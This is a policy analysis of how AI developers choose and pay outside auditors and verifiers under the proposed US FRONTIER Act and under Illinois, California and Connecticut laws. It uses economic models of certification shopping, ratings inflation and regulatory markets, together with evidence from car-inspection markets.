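The U.S. House of Representatives bill *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It sets different rules for two sizes of company, based on revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years, including affiliates. A "large" developer had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion. A "very large" one had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

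Every large developer would have to publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Each year, it would have to hire a third party to audit whether it had followed the framework. The auditor would not need a licence but would have to show competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the developer nor the auditor could hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make the fee depend on the result.

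Very large developers would also need an independent verification organisation (IVO), a government-licensed private assessor. The IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's safety measures were adequate, which is harder than checking whether the company had followed its own rules. Suppose a framework requires the developer to ask every new model 20 questions about biological weapons before release. The annual auditor would check that the developer asked them, while the IVO would have to decide whether they are enough to find out what the model can do.

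The bill's test of adequacy is loose. A developer reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level when a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, given the probability and size of both. Two competent IVOs could easily reach different answers about the same model, since each would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

Under section 3(c), an Under Secretary of Commerce would write the licensing rules within 180 days of enactment. Each applicant would submit a plan setting out its benchmarks, methods, staff qualifications and procedure for correcting deficiencies. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. The rules would also set minimum requirements for assessments. IVOs could use different methods as long as they met those requirements, and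 a developer could pick the IVO whose methods suited it.

The government would have to revoke a licence if, for example, the IVO departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. The same would apply if models the IVO had verified turned out not to meet the acceptable level. In that case, the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer then failed to make, which gives it a reason to record unwelcome findings.

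The bill explicitly bans financial interests and fees that depend on the result only for the unlicensed auditor. For IVOs, it instead tells the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and to make IVOs disclose where their money comes from. Those rules could be stricter or weaker than the bans. The Under Secretary would have to decide, for instance, whether a firm that gets all its income from three AI developers is independent of the industry.

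The bill gives the developer less control over an IVO's findings than over an auditor's. An auditor's report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to the government. An IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore cannot negotiate over a finished report before the government sees it, though it might still influence a draft.

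The developer has 14 days after receiving the IVO's report to tell the IVO how it will respond to the recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that response is adequate. If the IVO later decides that a favourable finding no longer holds, it must file a new report within seven days. It has 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, which is probably the bill's best check on a lenient IVO.

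The bill protects IVOs almost completely from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they have assessed. A victim could sue only over death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the bill and the government's rules would be protected from that claim too.

Suppose a model helped attackers destroy the data of thousands of companies, causing $3 billion in damage but no injuries. Nobody could recover those losses from the IVO that approved the model, even if the IVO knew the model was dangerous. The bill forbids IVOs to knowingly misrepresent their findings, but its section on verification provides fines only for developers, so a dishonest IVO would mainly risk losing its licence.

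One argument for the immunity is that a single lawsuit after a catastrophe could bankrupt a small assessor, so few firms might apply for a licence without it. But immunity also removes one of the usual penalties for a careless assessment. The unlicensed auditor, whose task is easier, would not get immunity.

The developer would choose its IVO, and the section on verification neither limits how often it could switch nor requires it to explain why. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this arrangement gives IVOs a financial incentive that may conflict with high safety standards. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would risk their own capital on their judgement. Supporters of competing private regulators expect competition to produce better standards.

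The bill's sponsors evidently foresaw some of the danger. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would have to report every year on the market for IVOs. It would count the licensed firms, assess whether they could meet demand and identify threats to their independence. The report would not have to say how often developers change IVOs or how many deficiencies each IVO finds, although both figures would help investigators look for certification shopping.

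### Illinois requires audits and California registers auditors

Illinois is the first US state to require annual audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. The audit requirement applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A laboratory with large investors but little revenue might be exempt in Illinois and still count as large under the FRONTIER Act.

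Illinois's rules for auditors resemble those for the federal bill's unlicensed auditor. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must have demonstrated competence in the safety of frontier models, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer may hire any auditor that meets these conditions. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) adds that auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Auditors of frontier models have had little time to agree on such standards, which accountants have spent decades building for financial statements.

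The auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, assesses its internal controls and identifies material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Outsiders will see more than they would from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If the redactions left enough detail, they could compare different auditors' reports over several years and notice if one auditor never found anything wrong.

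Illinois law gives developers some reason to want a favorable audit. Latham & Watkins report that a first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, though only the attorney general can seek these penalties. Cooley warns its clients that a severe audit could serve as evidence against the developer, so a mild one would give the state less to act on. The penalties are small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and a damaging public report might cost it more in lost customers.

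California is setting up a system to approve and register AI auditors, but neither its frontier model law nor New York's requires developers to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a rewritten version of the state's verification bill, SB 813, on 9 September 2026, although LawAI describes the bill as having failed.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private organisation, so a lenient assessor could have saved a developer a great deal of money after an accident. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit under a recognised standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. A developer could show a court that it passed an audit, but the injured person could reply that the audit was poor.

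SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and procedures for designating IVOs. Applicants will propose their own benchmarks and methods, as they would under the federal bill. An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but the fee may not depend on the result. Under the law, no developer has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

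To avoid duplicated work, the agency must, where practicable, accept audits prepared for substantially similar requirements under its own rules. This would save companies some money, but if the agency interprets "substantially similar" loosely, they could use an easier audit from elsewhere in place of a harder Californian one.

A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must have no interests that would impair their independence, and may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these rules, and the state's accountancy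 board investigates complaints against them.

The effect is limited because the definition of a covered audit includes only audits of controls, processes or systems that are necessary for compliance with state law. If the ranking-software vendor bought an AIUC-1 certificate to satisfy its customers, the auditor would probably not need to register, since no California law requires the certificate. Much of the market for voluntary assurance may therefore remain outside the register.

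Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the two laws, while the Business Software Alliance, an industry association, opposed them. The association said that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, which could add to fragmentation. The provision on similar audits addresses part of that complaint, but only if the agency uses it well.

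### Connecticut's pilot with five verifiers

Connecticut's law lets assessors set more of the standards. Governor Ned Lamont signed it on 27 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026). Section 33 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), originally Senate Bill 5, creates a pilot programme that runs from 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2030. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs, and developers may choose whether to use one.

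Each applicant names the risks it will check and proposes its own definition of an acceptable level for each, along with the metrics, target levels and testing method. The department and each approved IVO then sign an agreement that sets minimum standards for verification. The act does not require the five agreements to set the same minimum standards.

Imagine two IVOs that both cover dangerous medical advice from chatbots. One allows at most one dangerous answer in 10,000, and the other allows up to one in 1,000. A chatbot that gives one dangerous answer in 2,000 would fail with the stricter IVO and pass with the more lenient one. Its developer could learn this from its own tests before approaching either IVO. The department could prevent this by refusing the weaker definition, but it would first have to decide which error rate is acceptable, a decision the pilot initially leaves to the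 applicants.

If somebody sues over personal injury or property damage caused by a verified model, the developer may present the verification as evidence, as long as the harm falls within the scope that the state approved. The developer loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO in an important way or ignored a correction that the IVO required. In the state's own enforcement cases, the verification is not admissible and creates no presumption in the developer's favour.

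These limits reduce the benefit of certification shopping. In the chatbot example, a plaintiff's lawyer could point out that another approved IVO allowed only a tenth as many dangerous answers. It is hard to predict how much weight a court would give that, since no case can arise before the pilot begins.

The department can suspend or remove an IVO if a verified model causes the kind of harm the programme was meant to prevent and the harm reveals a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. An IVO that passes a bad model therefore risks its place in the pilot, but only after someone has been hurt and the department has traced the harm to the IVO's methods. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028. It must also recommend legislation under which Connecticut and other states would recognise one another's schemes where that would be useful.

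Virginia may become one of those states. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend a law. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, legislators will probably consider a bill in early 2027. If Virginia approves its own IVOs, a verifier that Connecticut rejects could apply there. If the two states also recognized each other's approvals, approval from the less strict state would count in both.

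### Where leniency would pay most

The White House accord gives developers the most freedom to choose an assessor because it does not specify who qualifies. But the reward for passing is mostly reputational, so a company that chose an obviously weak auditor might gain little.

A very large developer would probably gain most from a lenient assessor under the FRONTIER Act, if Congress passes it. The IVO's opinion could lead to expensive corrections or contribute to the suspension of a model that earns billions of dollars. The developer would choose among IVOs with different methods, and an IVO would face little risk from lawsuits. Licensing and repeat assessments could offset much of this, but their strength depends on rules that nobody has written yet.

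In the EU, a provider of biometric systems may need a certificate before it can sell its product. Shopping for an assessor is riskier there than under any of the American regimes because information about refusals is shared. Shopping might be easy in Connecticut, but a pass there is worth much less.

| Regime | Is outside assessment compulsory? | Who may assess | Who chooses and pays | What a pass earns | Gain from a lenient assessor |
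|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most uses in Annex III | No | The provider itself | Nobody | Access to the EU market | None, as there is no outside assessor |
| EU AI Act, biometrics | Yes, unless the provider fully applies harmonised standards | A notified body, or a public authority for police and similar uses | The provider, except for police and similar uses | Access to the EU market | High, but other notified bodies learn of refusals |
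| White House accord | No, it is a voluntary pledge | The accord does not say | The company | Reputation | Moderate, with the freest choice |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), large developers | Yes, every year | A competent third party with no licence | The developer | Evidence that it followed its own framework | Moderate |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), very large developers | Yes, at least every six months, plus the yearly audit | A licensed IVO | The developer | Fewer corrections and less risk of suspension | **Highest** |
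| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | A competent, independent third party | The developer | Less risk of penalties and bad publicity | Moderate |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | From 2029, a registered auditor, which the state may also designate as an IVO | The developer | Evidence in court, which is not conclusive | Low to moderate |
| Connecticut pilot | No | One of up to five approved IVOs | The developer chooses and would normally pay | Evidence in some private lawsuits | Low to moderate, though standards may differ widely |

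## Why might competing schemes become lenient, and when would they not?

Most laws and pledges that call for an outside assessor let the developer choose one. Because of that choice, bad systems can get certificates even if every assessor is honest and no scheme lowers its requirements.

### Five honest assessors

Suppose a scheme scores AI systems for safety and passes those that get at least 75 points. One system's true score is 70, so it should fail. But an assessor can try only some of the things users might type and has to judge borderline answers, so the measured score differs from the true one. Suppose the errors are independent between assessors and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The system passes if an assessor overrates it by at least 5 points, which happens about 16% of the time.

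If the developer goes to several assessors, its chance of passing at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance of passing a single assessment and n is the number of assessors. Two assessors give the developer a 29% chance, five give it 58% and ten give it 82%. The developer can then advertise the pass and keep quiet about the failures.

The result depends heavily on how noisy the measurements are. It also depends on whether the assessors make the same mistakes.

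| Standard deviation of errors | Correlation between assessors | Chance of passing one assessment | Chance of passing at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0 | 0.6% | 3% |
| 5 points | 0 | 16% | 58% |
| 10 points | 0 | 31% | 84% |
| 5 points | 0.5 | 16% | 41% |
| 5 points | 0.9 | 16% | 26% |

Assessors' errors are correlated when, for instance, all five use the same published test questions and the system happens to do unusually well on them. A second opinion then adds little, so the developer gains less by asking for one. But the certificate is no more accurate, because all the assessors make the same error.

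Certification shopping also depends on the developer being able to hide its failures. If buyers saw all five scores, they could take the average, which would reach 75 only about 1% of the time. Five assessments are therefore much better than one when the results are public, but much worse when the developer picks which result to show. The same is true of using varied testing methods, because they make errors less correlated.

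Shopping also makes other developers' certificates less informative. Suppose half the systems on the market have a true score of 80 and the other half have 70. If every developer applies once, 16% of certificates go to the weaker systems. If every developer keeps applying until it passes or has tried five times, 37% of certificates go to them.

The scheme could respond by raising its pass mark to about 79, which would bring the weaker system's chance of passing at least once in five attempts back down to 16%. But a developer with a score of 80 that applied only once would then pass 57% of the time instead of 84%, which would give it a good reason to start shopping too.

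The cost of each attempt limits certification shopping. At $50,000 per assessment and a 16% chance of success, another attempt pays only if the certificate is worth more than about $315,000. That will deter many small vendors but not a company with a large contract at stake. The calculation assumes that the system stays the same between attempts, since a developer that fixes the problem before reapplying isn't shopping.

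### When certifiers want the fee

Economists took a strong interest in this problem after 2007, when many complex securities with top credit ratings collapsed. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) describes an earlier model by Skreta and Veldkamp that resembles the example above. In that model, rating agencies report their findings truthfully, but some investors are naive about how the published ratings were selected. The noisier the agencies' information, the more the issuer of a security gains by shopping. Issuers therefore gain more when the product is complex, because honest assessors are more likely to disagree about it. An AI agent that books travel and answers e-mail is harder to score than a step counter, so its developer has more to gain from a second opinion.

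Bolton and colleagues drop the assumption that agencies are honest. In their model, a good investment never defaults and a bad one defaults with some probability. An agency studies the investment and gets a signal of its quality that is right more often than not. The agency shows the issuer the rating it proposes, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Since a bad rating puts investors off, no issuer buys one, and an agency that reports bad news earns nothing.

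Whether the agency lies depends on its reputation and on the share of "trusting" investors, who take ratings at face value. If every investor were sophisticated enough to see the agency's incentives, a rating from an agency that gave only good ratings would be worthless, and nobody would pay for it. Reputation matters because if an investment defaults and investors find that the agency had seen a bad signal, they ignore its ratings from then on, and it loses its future profits.

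The agency therefore inflates its rating when

fee > e × p × R

where e is the probability that the agency's signal is right, p is the probability that a bad investment defaults, and R is the value of the agency's reputation. Suppose the signal is right 80% of the time, bad investments default 10% of the time and the reputation is worth $50 million. The expected cost of lying is then $4 million, and the agency lies for any larger fee. In a boom, when only 5% of bad investments default, it lies for anything above $2 million. Bolton and colleagues conclude that inflation is likeliest in good times, when lies are harder to expose and more investors are trusting. It is also likelier with large or repeat clients, because the agency has more income to lose.

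A second rating agency could make ratings more honest or less. Investors could compare two ratings, and competition reduces the fee each agency can charge for a good rating, which weakens the temptation to lie. But competition probably also reduces the future profits an agency would lose by lying, and it lets the issuer shop for the more favorable rating.

Suppose both agencies are honest and each is right 80% of the time. A bad investment gets a good rating from a single agency 20% of the time, but it gets at least one good rating from two agencies 36% of the time. When the ratings conflict, they cancel out, and the chance that the investment is good is still 50%. But the issuer publishes only the good rating, so trusting investors believe the chance is 80%.

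Bolton and colleagues find that two agencies serve the economy worse than one for a broad range of assumptions. The result always holds in their two-period version of the model, where an agency's reputation depends on the business it expects later. This is a stronger claim than most critics of competing AI schemes make, and it depends on several assumptions. Investors in the model can always tell, after a default, whether the agency lied. The benchmark also counts trusting investors' mistakes as losses, even though those investors wanted to buy.

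Competition can also make firms more honest, as it does in an earlier model by the same economists, where banks advise customers about financial products that they also sell. A customer needs only one such product, so a bank has to show truthfully how its own differs from its rivals'. Ratings are different because an issuer can buy two that reinforce each other. A monopoly doesn't guarantee accurate ratings either. Bolton and colleagues cite a model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet in which a lone agency builds a reputation with accurate ratings and then profits from it by selling inflated ones.

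AI assurance seems to meet the conditions for ratings inflation fairly well. Bolton and colleagues suggest that a trusting investor might be a fund manager whose pay hardly depends on returns, or one required to buy highly rated securities. A purchasing officer who needs "an AI certificate" before signing a contract is in much the same position.

The chance of exposure may also be lower in AI than in finance. Bond defaults are public, whereas the vendor's ranking software could reject older applicants for years without any employer noticing. Anyone who did notice would still have to show that the certifier knew about the problem or should have found it.

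It is less clear whether the fee depends on the outcome. Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers charge a fee whether or not the client passes, and several of the American laws and bills forbid fees that depend on the result. In Bolton and colleagues' model, paying a rating agency in advance removes its reason to lie. But the issuer can still hide a bad rating, so they would also make agencies publish every rating that an issuer requests. They warn that an agency sure of its fee may put less effort into accuracy, so they also want a regulator to monitor its methods. Their model leaves out a certifier's interest in selling the client another annual audit, which advance payment does not remove.

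### Buyers who know which certificates are strict

In other models, leniency has a drawback. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes an owner who wants users to adopt a technology and can choose among certifiers. Some certifiers sympathise with the owner, while others care more about users. A tough certifier is less likely to approve the technology, but its approval persuades more users.

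Suppose hospitals will buy a diagnostic tool only if they think it has at least a 70% chance of working. They know that a strict certifier and a lenient one both pass every tool that works, but that the strict one also passes 10% of tools that don't work, and the lenient one passes 50%.

| | Well-known maker | Unknown start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals' initial belief that the tool works | 60% | 30% |
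| Belief after a lenient certificate | 75% | 46% |
| Belief after a strict certificate | 94% | 81% |
| Chance of getting a lenient certificate | 80% | 65% |
| Chance of getting a strict certificate | 64% | 37% |

The well-known maker chooses the lenient certifier because its certificate is easier to get and is enough to make the sale. The start-up has to choose the strict one. It would probably pass the lenient assessment, but that certificate wouldn't persuade any hospital to buy the tool. Lerner and Tirole find more generally that owners of more attractive technologies choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users. A lenient certificate on a famous company's product therefore doesn't prove that the product is poor.

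Some empirical evidence supports this. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, found that better technical standards tended to go through organisations friendlier to their sponsors. This is a correlation among standard-setting bodies, whose members are often engineers who know the technology well, whereas buyers of AI certificates usually know much less.

In this model, leniency has a limit, because no one would pay for a certificate that every applicant receives. In *Certifying New Technologies* (2005), Farhi, Lerner and Tirole similarly find that, in a simple setting, a standards body can certify a technology effectively only if it gives enough weight to users' interests.

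But the floor exists only if buyers know how strict each certifier is. If the hospitals in the example could not tell the two certificates apart, the start-up would go to the lenient certifier as well. Hospitals might learn to distinguish HITRUST's certificate from URAC's, because these have different names and published requirements. They are much less likely to distinguish two ISO/IEC 42001 certificates from different firms. So the argument is stronger for competition between schemes than between certifiers within one scheme.

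### Hidden rejections and the easier certificate

In *Fear of Rejection?*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2008) examine what happens when certifiers do not disclose rejections. In their model, a top-tier certifier approves only high-quality products, while a second-tier certifier also approves ordinary ones. All certifiers keep to their announced standards, which buyers know. An applicant can start at the top and move down if it fails, as researchers do when they submit a paper to journals, or it can go straight to the second tier.

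Starting at the top has two costs. A rejected applicant loses time, and buyers may hear about the rejection. Let q be the share of products that are of high quality, and S(x) the revenue from a product when buyers think its chance of being high quality is x. Let δ be the fraction of revenue that remains after the delay and d the chance that buyers learn of the rejection. In the simplest version, where revenue depends only on what buyers believe, applicants start at the top if

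q[S(1) − S(q)] > (1 − q)[(1 − δ)S(q) + δd(S(q) − S(0))]

The left side is the expected gain from having high quality recognised, and the right side is the expected loss from the delay and from the stigma of rejection.

Suppose an excellent AI tool is worth $100 to a user and an ordinary one $40, and 40% of tools are excellent. Developers do not know which kind they have, and they charge buyers the expected value. A rejection costs 10% of revenue through delay. If rejections stay hidden, applying to the strict certifier first brings an expected gain of $14.40 from passing and an expected loss of $3.84 from rejection, so developers try it. If buyers always learn about rejections, the expected loss rises to $16.80, and developers go straight to the easier certifier.

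Developers as a group are better off when rejections are disclosed. If they all try the strict certifier first, buyers realise that any tool with the easier certificate has probably failed the harder test, and they pay only $40 for it. Average revenue is then $61.60. If all developers go straight to the easier certifier, buyers cannot tell the tools apart and pay $64 for each. But no developer would stick to that arrangement if rejections were secret, because it could expect about $75 by trying the strict certifier first.

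Certifiers, including monopolists, will not voluntarily disclose rejections, because applicants would then avoid them. Farhi and colleagues also rule out strict certifiers agreeing among themselves to disclose, since the agreement would either change nothing or drive them out of business. A regulator would have to require disclosure, as the EU's AI Act does for refusals by notified bodies.

Users might not gain from such a rule. In the example, they pay exactly what they expect the product to be worth, with or without it. Under other assumptions about prices, Farhi and colleagues find that disclosure can help or harm users. They also find that when developers can invest in quality, disclosure can lead all of them to choose the easier certificate, which gives them less reason to make an excellent product. However, they note that the case for disclosure is stronger if users are naive, as many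 buyers of AI certificates probably are.

This differs from the example of the five assessors, where disclosure was plainly good because the assessors made random errors and the disclosed failures helped buyers correct for those errors. Here, certifiers make no errors, and buyers already discount the easier certificate. A rule that makes assessors disclose rejections should therefore do most good where assessments are noisy and buyers cannot tell how demanding a certificate is. It could do harm where a demanding certificate depends on developers' willingness to risk failure.

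Demand for speed can also draw developers to less careful certifiers. Farhi and colleagues also model certifiers that work faster but make more mistakes. Under some conditions, starting with a quick certifier becomes more attractive as more developers do it. Buyers know that the quick certifier rejects some excellent products by mistake, so they attach less stigma to a product that later appears with a second-tier certificate. An AI developer that releases a new model every few weeks cannot wait three months for a careful assessment, so AI developers could come to favor quick certifiers even if none of them wanted a lenient result.

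### Letting licensed verifiers compete

Supporters of competition accept that private certifiers may skimp on assessments if nobody supervises them, but argue that a government can design the market so that skimping is unprofitable.

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, make the fullest case. Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark works for Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. They see two problems with present policy: governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and the industry bodies that could write them have no democratic mandate to decide, for instance, how much unfairness is acceptable in hiring.

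They propose to separate those two tasks. The government would set the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and government-licensed private regulators would invent ways to achieve it. AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one and switch. A private regulator might write rules and inspect records in the traditional way, or it might use its own software to analyse the cars' data and spot dangerous driving before a crash.

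Hadfield and Clark say that the regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality. To get and keep a licence, each would have to show that its methods achieve the outcome the government sets. If one regulator's clients had too many accidents, the government could suspend or revoke its licence. The licence would play the role that reputation plays in Bolton and colleagues' model, except that the government would decide when a regulator loses it, so the system would not depend on buyers telling a strict regulator from a lax one.

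The approach would also let a government supervise five or ten regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies. Rival regulators would have an incentive to report one another for cheating. The prospect of profit could attract engineers and investors to AI testing, which public agencies find hard to do.

Hadfield and Clark also think that licensing private regulators could reduce fragmentation between countries. They imagine seven private regulators of face recognition, some of which check training data while others test the finished system. One country might license all seven and another only six, and a company could reach both markets through any regulator that both had licensed. The countries would not need to agree on a common standard. Poorer countries could rely on richer countries' supervision, although a richer country's mistake would then spread to the countries relying on it.

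*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. A government commission would license several private bodies, which would set standards and audit developers once a year. A certified developer could not be sued for harm that users caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Ball anticipates that many developers might choose the most lenient body, and proposes a penalty to deter them. If a private body is negligent, the commission can revoke its licence, and all its clients lose their legal protection at once. If companies A and B both use a lax body, and B's poorly supervised model causes serious harm, revocation would remove A's protection as well as B's. Each developer therefore has a reason to avoid a body that accepts reckless clients.

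This reverses the usual incentive by giving developers a reason to want a strict assessor. Several American laws and bills on independent verification organisations include parts of these ideas, though they usually let verifiers propose more of the standards than Hadfield and Clark would.

### Can the government measure the outcome?

The argument works well for self-driving cars because governments can compare crash rates. Suppose two private regulators each oversee cars that drive 100 million miles a year. Cars under one regulator crash twice per million miles and cars under the other crash four times, which makes 200 crashes a year against 400. A government would soon notice the difference, provided that the cars drive on similar roads.

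Catastrophic risks are much harder to judge from a verifier's record. Suppose a strict verifier holds each client's chance of causing a catastrophe to 0.1% a year, while a lax one lets it rise to 0.2%. Each has five clients. After ten years, the strict verifier has a 95% chance of a clean record, and the lax one has a 90% chance. The government would learn almost nothing from comparing their records, even though the lax verifier had allowed twice the risk.

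It would therefore have to measure something else, such as how a model behaves in tests. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for generative AI that does this. It requires a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. The standard also limits how often the model may refuse acceptable questions, so that developers can't pass by making it refuse everything.

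A target like this is clear, but it brings back the problem of the five assessors. Suppose each verifier draws its own 500 questions, and a model refuses 94% of such questions in general. It should narrowly fail, but it would pass a single test about one time in five by luck. A verifier could also help its client train the model on questions very like those in the test, which would raise the score without making the model much safer when requests are phrased differently.

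Hadfield and Clark also allow outcomes to be stated as principles. For biological weapons, they suggest that a group of government experts could license testing firms whose work "warrants high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and revise their view as they learned more. This is sensible, but it gives up much of the original advantage, because judging the firms' methods requires the technical skill that the government lacked in the first place. Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would still need to recruit experts, though perhaps fewer than if it tested every model itself.

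Ball expects lawmakers to set numerical targets later, as they gather data on harm. But his proposal would remove some of the lawsuits that produce such data, and he notes that damages are hard to estimate without litigation.

### Will the government revoke a licence?

The threat of revocation deters a verifier only if revocation is likely enough. Suppose leniency brings in extra clients worth $10 million a year, and the licence is worth $100 million in future profits. The verifier gains from being lenient unless its chance of losing the licence is at least 10% a year. For the lax verifier described above, that chance would be only about 1% if the government acted only after a catastrophe. To deter it, the government would have to repeat a sample of the verifier's assessments and punish poor work before anybody was hurt.

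Hadfield and Clark see a lack of oversight as a core risk. They point to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which had no formal government oversight, and to Boeing's 737 MAX, where they blame underfunded supervision by the US aviation regulator. They say that regulatory markets cannot make up for a government that is unwilling to regulate.

A government might also have practical reasons to hesitate before revoking a lax body's licence. If one private body had certified four of the five largest developers, revoking its licence under Ball's scheme would expose all four to lawsuits at once. Ball calls revocation "a blunt instrument" and would reserve it for serious misconduct. But developers might think the government was less likely to revoke a lax body's licence if more of them used it, which is the opposite of what Ball intends.

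Voluntary membership also limits how strict the licensed bodies can be. A developer that finds them all too strict can decline to join and face lawsuits without the legal protection that membership provides. The bodies can therefore demand only as much as that protection is worth to their clients. A company that expects to lose few lawsuits would accept only light requirements.

The small number of frontier developers may be the biggest difficulty. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three companies could not support a competitive market, since each regulator needs several clients. Only six companies signed the White House accord. If they divided their business equally between two verifiers, each company would provide a third of its verifier's income. Losing such a client could badly hurt the verifier, and in Bolton and colleagues' model, clients like this receive the most generous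 treatment.

Making it easier to switch regulators would increase the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, but it would also make a client's threat to leave more believable. They suggest limiting each regulator's market share, which would prevent a monopoly but not reduce a large client's power. Their idea looks more promising for products such as hiring software or medical tools, which have many vendors and whose results a government can count.

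### Conditions for each outcome

These models make different predictions mainly because they make different assumptions about what buyers and governments can see.

- Convergence at a high level is most likely when a government sets one measurable outcome for all verifiers, repeats some of their assessments and is willing to revoke licences. There also have to be enough clients that a verifier can afford to lose one.
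- Fragmentation is most likely when buyers know how schemes differ and want different things from them. Strict and lenient certificates can then exist side by side for a long time, with well-known companies using some of the easier ones.
- A race to the bottom is most likely when buyers treat all certificates alike, developers can hide failed attempts, and a certifier gains more from keeping a client than it expects to lose through exposure. A few large clients and hard-to-measure risks make it more likely still.

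## What happened when certifiers competed for the same clients?

In theory, competition can make certifiers either more lenient or stricter. Researchers have measured its effect in several older markets where clients can choose among certifiers that offer much the same kind of verdict. Most certifiers became more lenient as rivals appeared, by amounts from barely noticeable to very large. In one market, though, the newcomer was stricter than the firm it challenged.

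### Car inspections in New York and Chile

New York State requires emissions tests and licenses private garages to carry them out. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing their cars. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a garage that loses a customer also loses years of that customer's repair work.

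*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. It compared stations with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, adjusting for each car's model, age and mileage. Each additional rival raised the chance of passing by less than 0.1 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, that is about one extra pass for every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed.

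The researchers inferred leniency from pass rates and did not catch anyone cheating. Better-kept cars in busy areas are unlikely to explain the results, because competition mainly affected the cars that are easier to cheat on. The test reads fault codes from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase the codes, but this also resets several self-checks, which the car completes only after further driving. The rules let cars from model years 1996 to 2000 pass with two self-checks unfinished and newer cars with only one, so cheating is easier on the older cars. Each extra rival raised the older cars' chance of passing by about 0.25 percentage points but made almost no difference for the newer ones.

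Other comparisons fit the same explanation. Police departments, universities and utilities run stations that test only their own vehicles. These stations have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Garages in their first year of testing responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established garages did. Most new garages closed within two years, so they probably needed customers badly.

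In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) argue that the effect was small because New York already had so many competing garages that one more could do little further harm. Their evidence comes from Chile, where the government decides by tender how many firms may inspect cars in each local market. About half of the markets have a single firm. In 13 markets, the government brought in another competitor.

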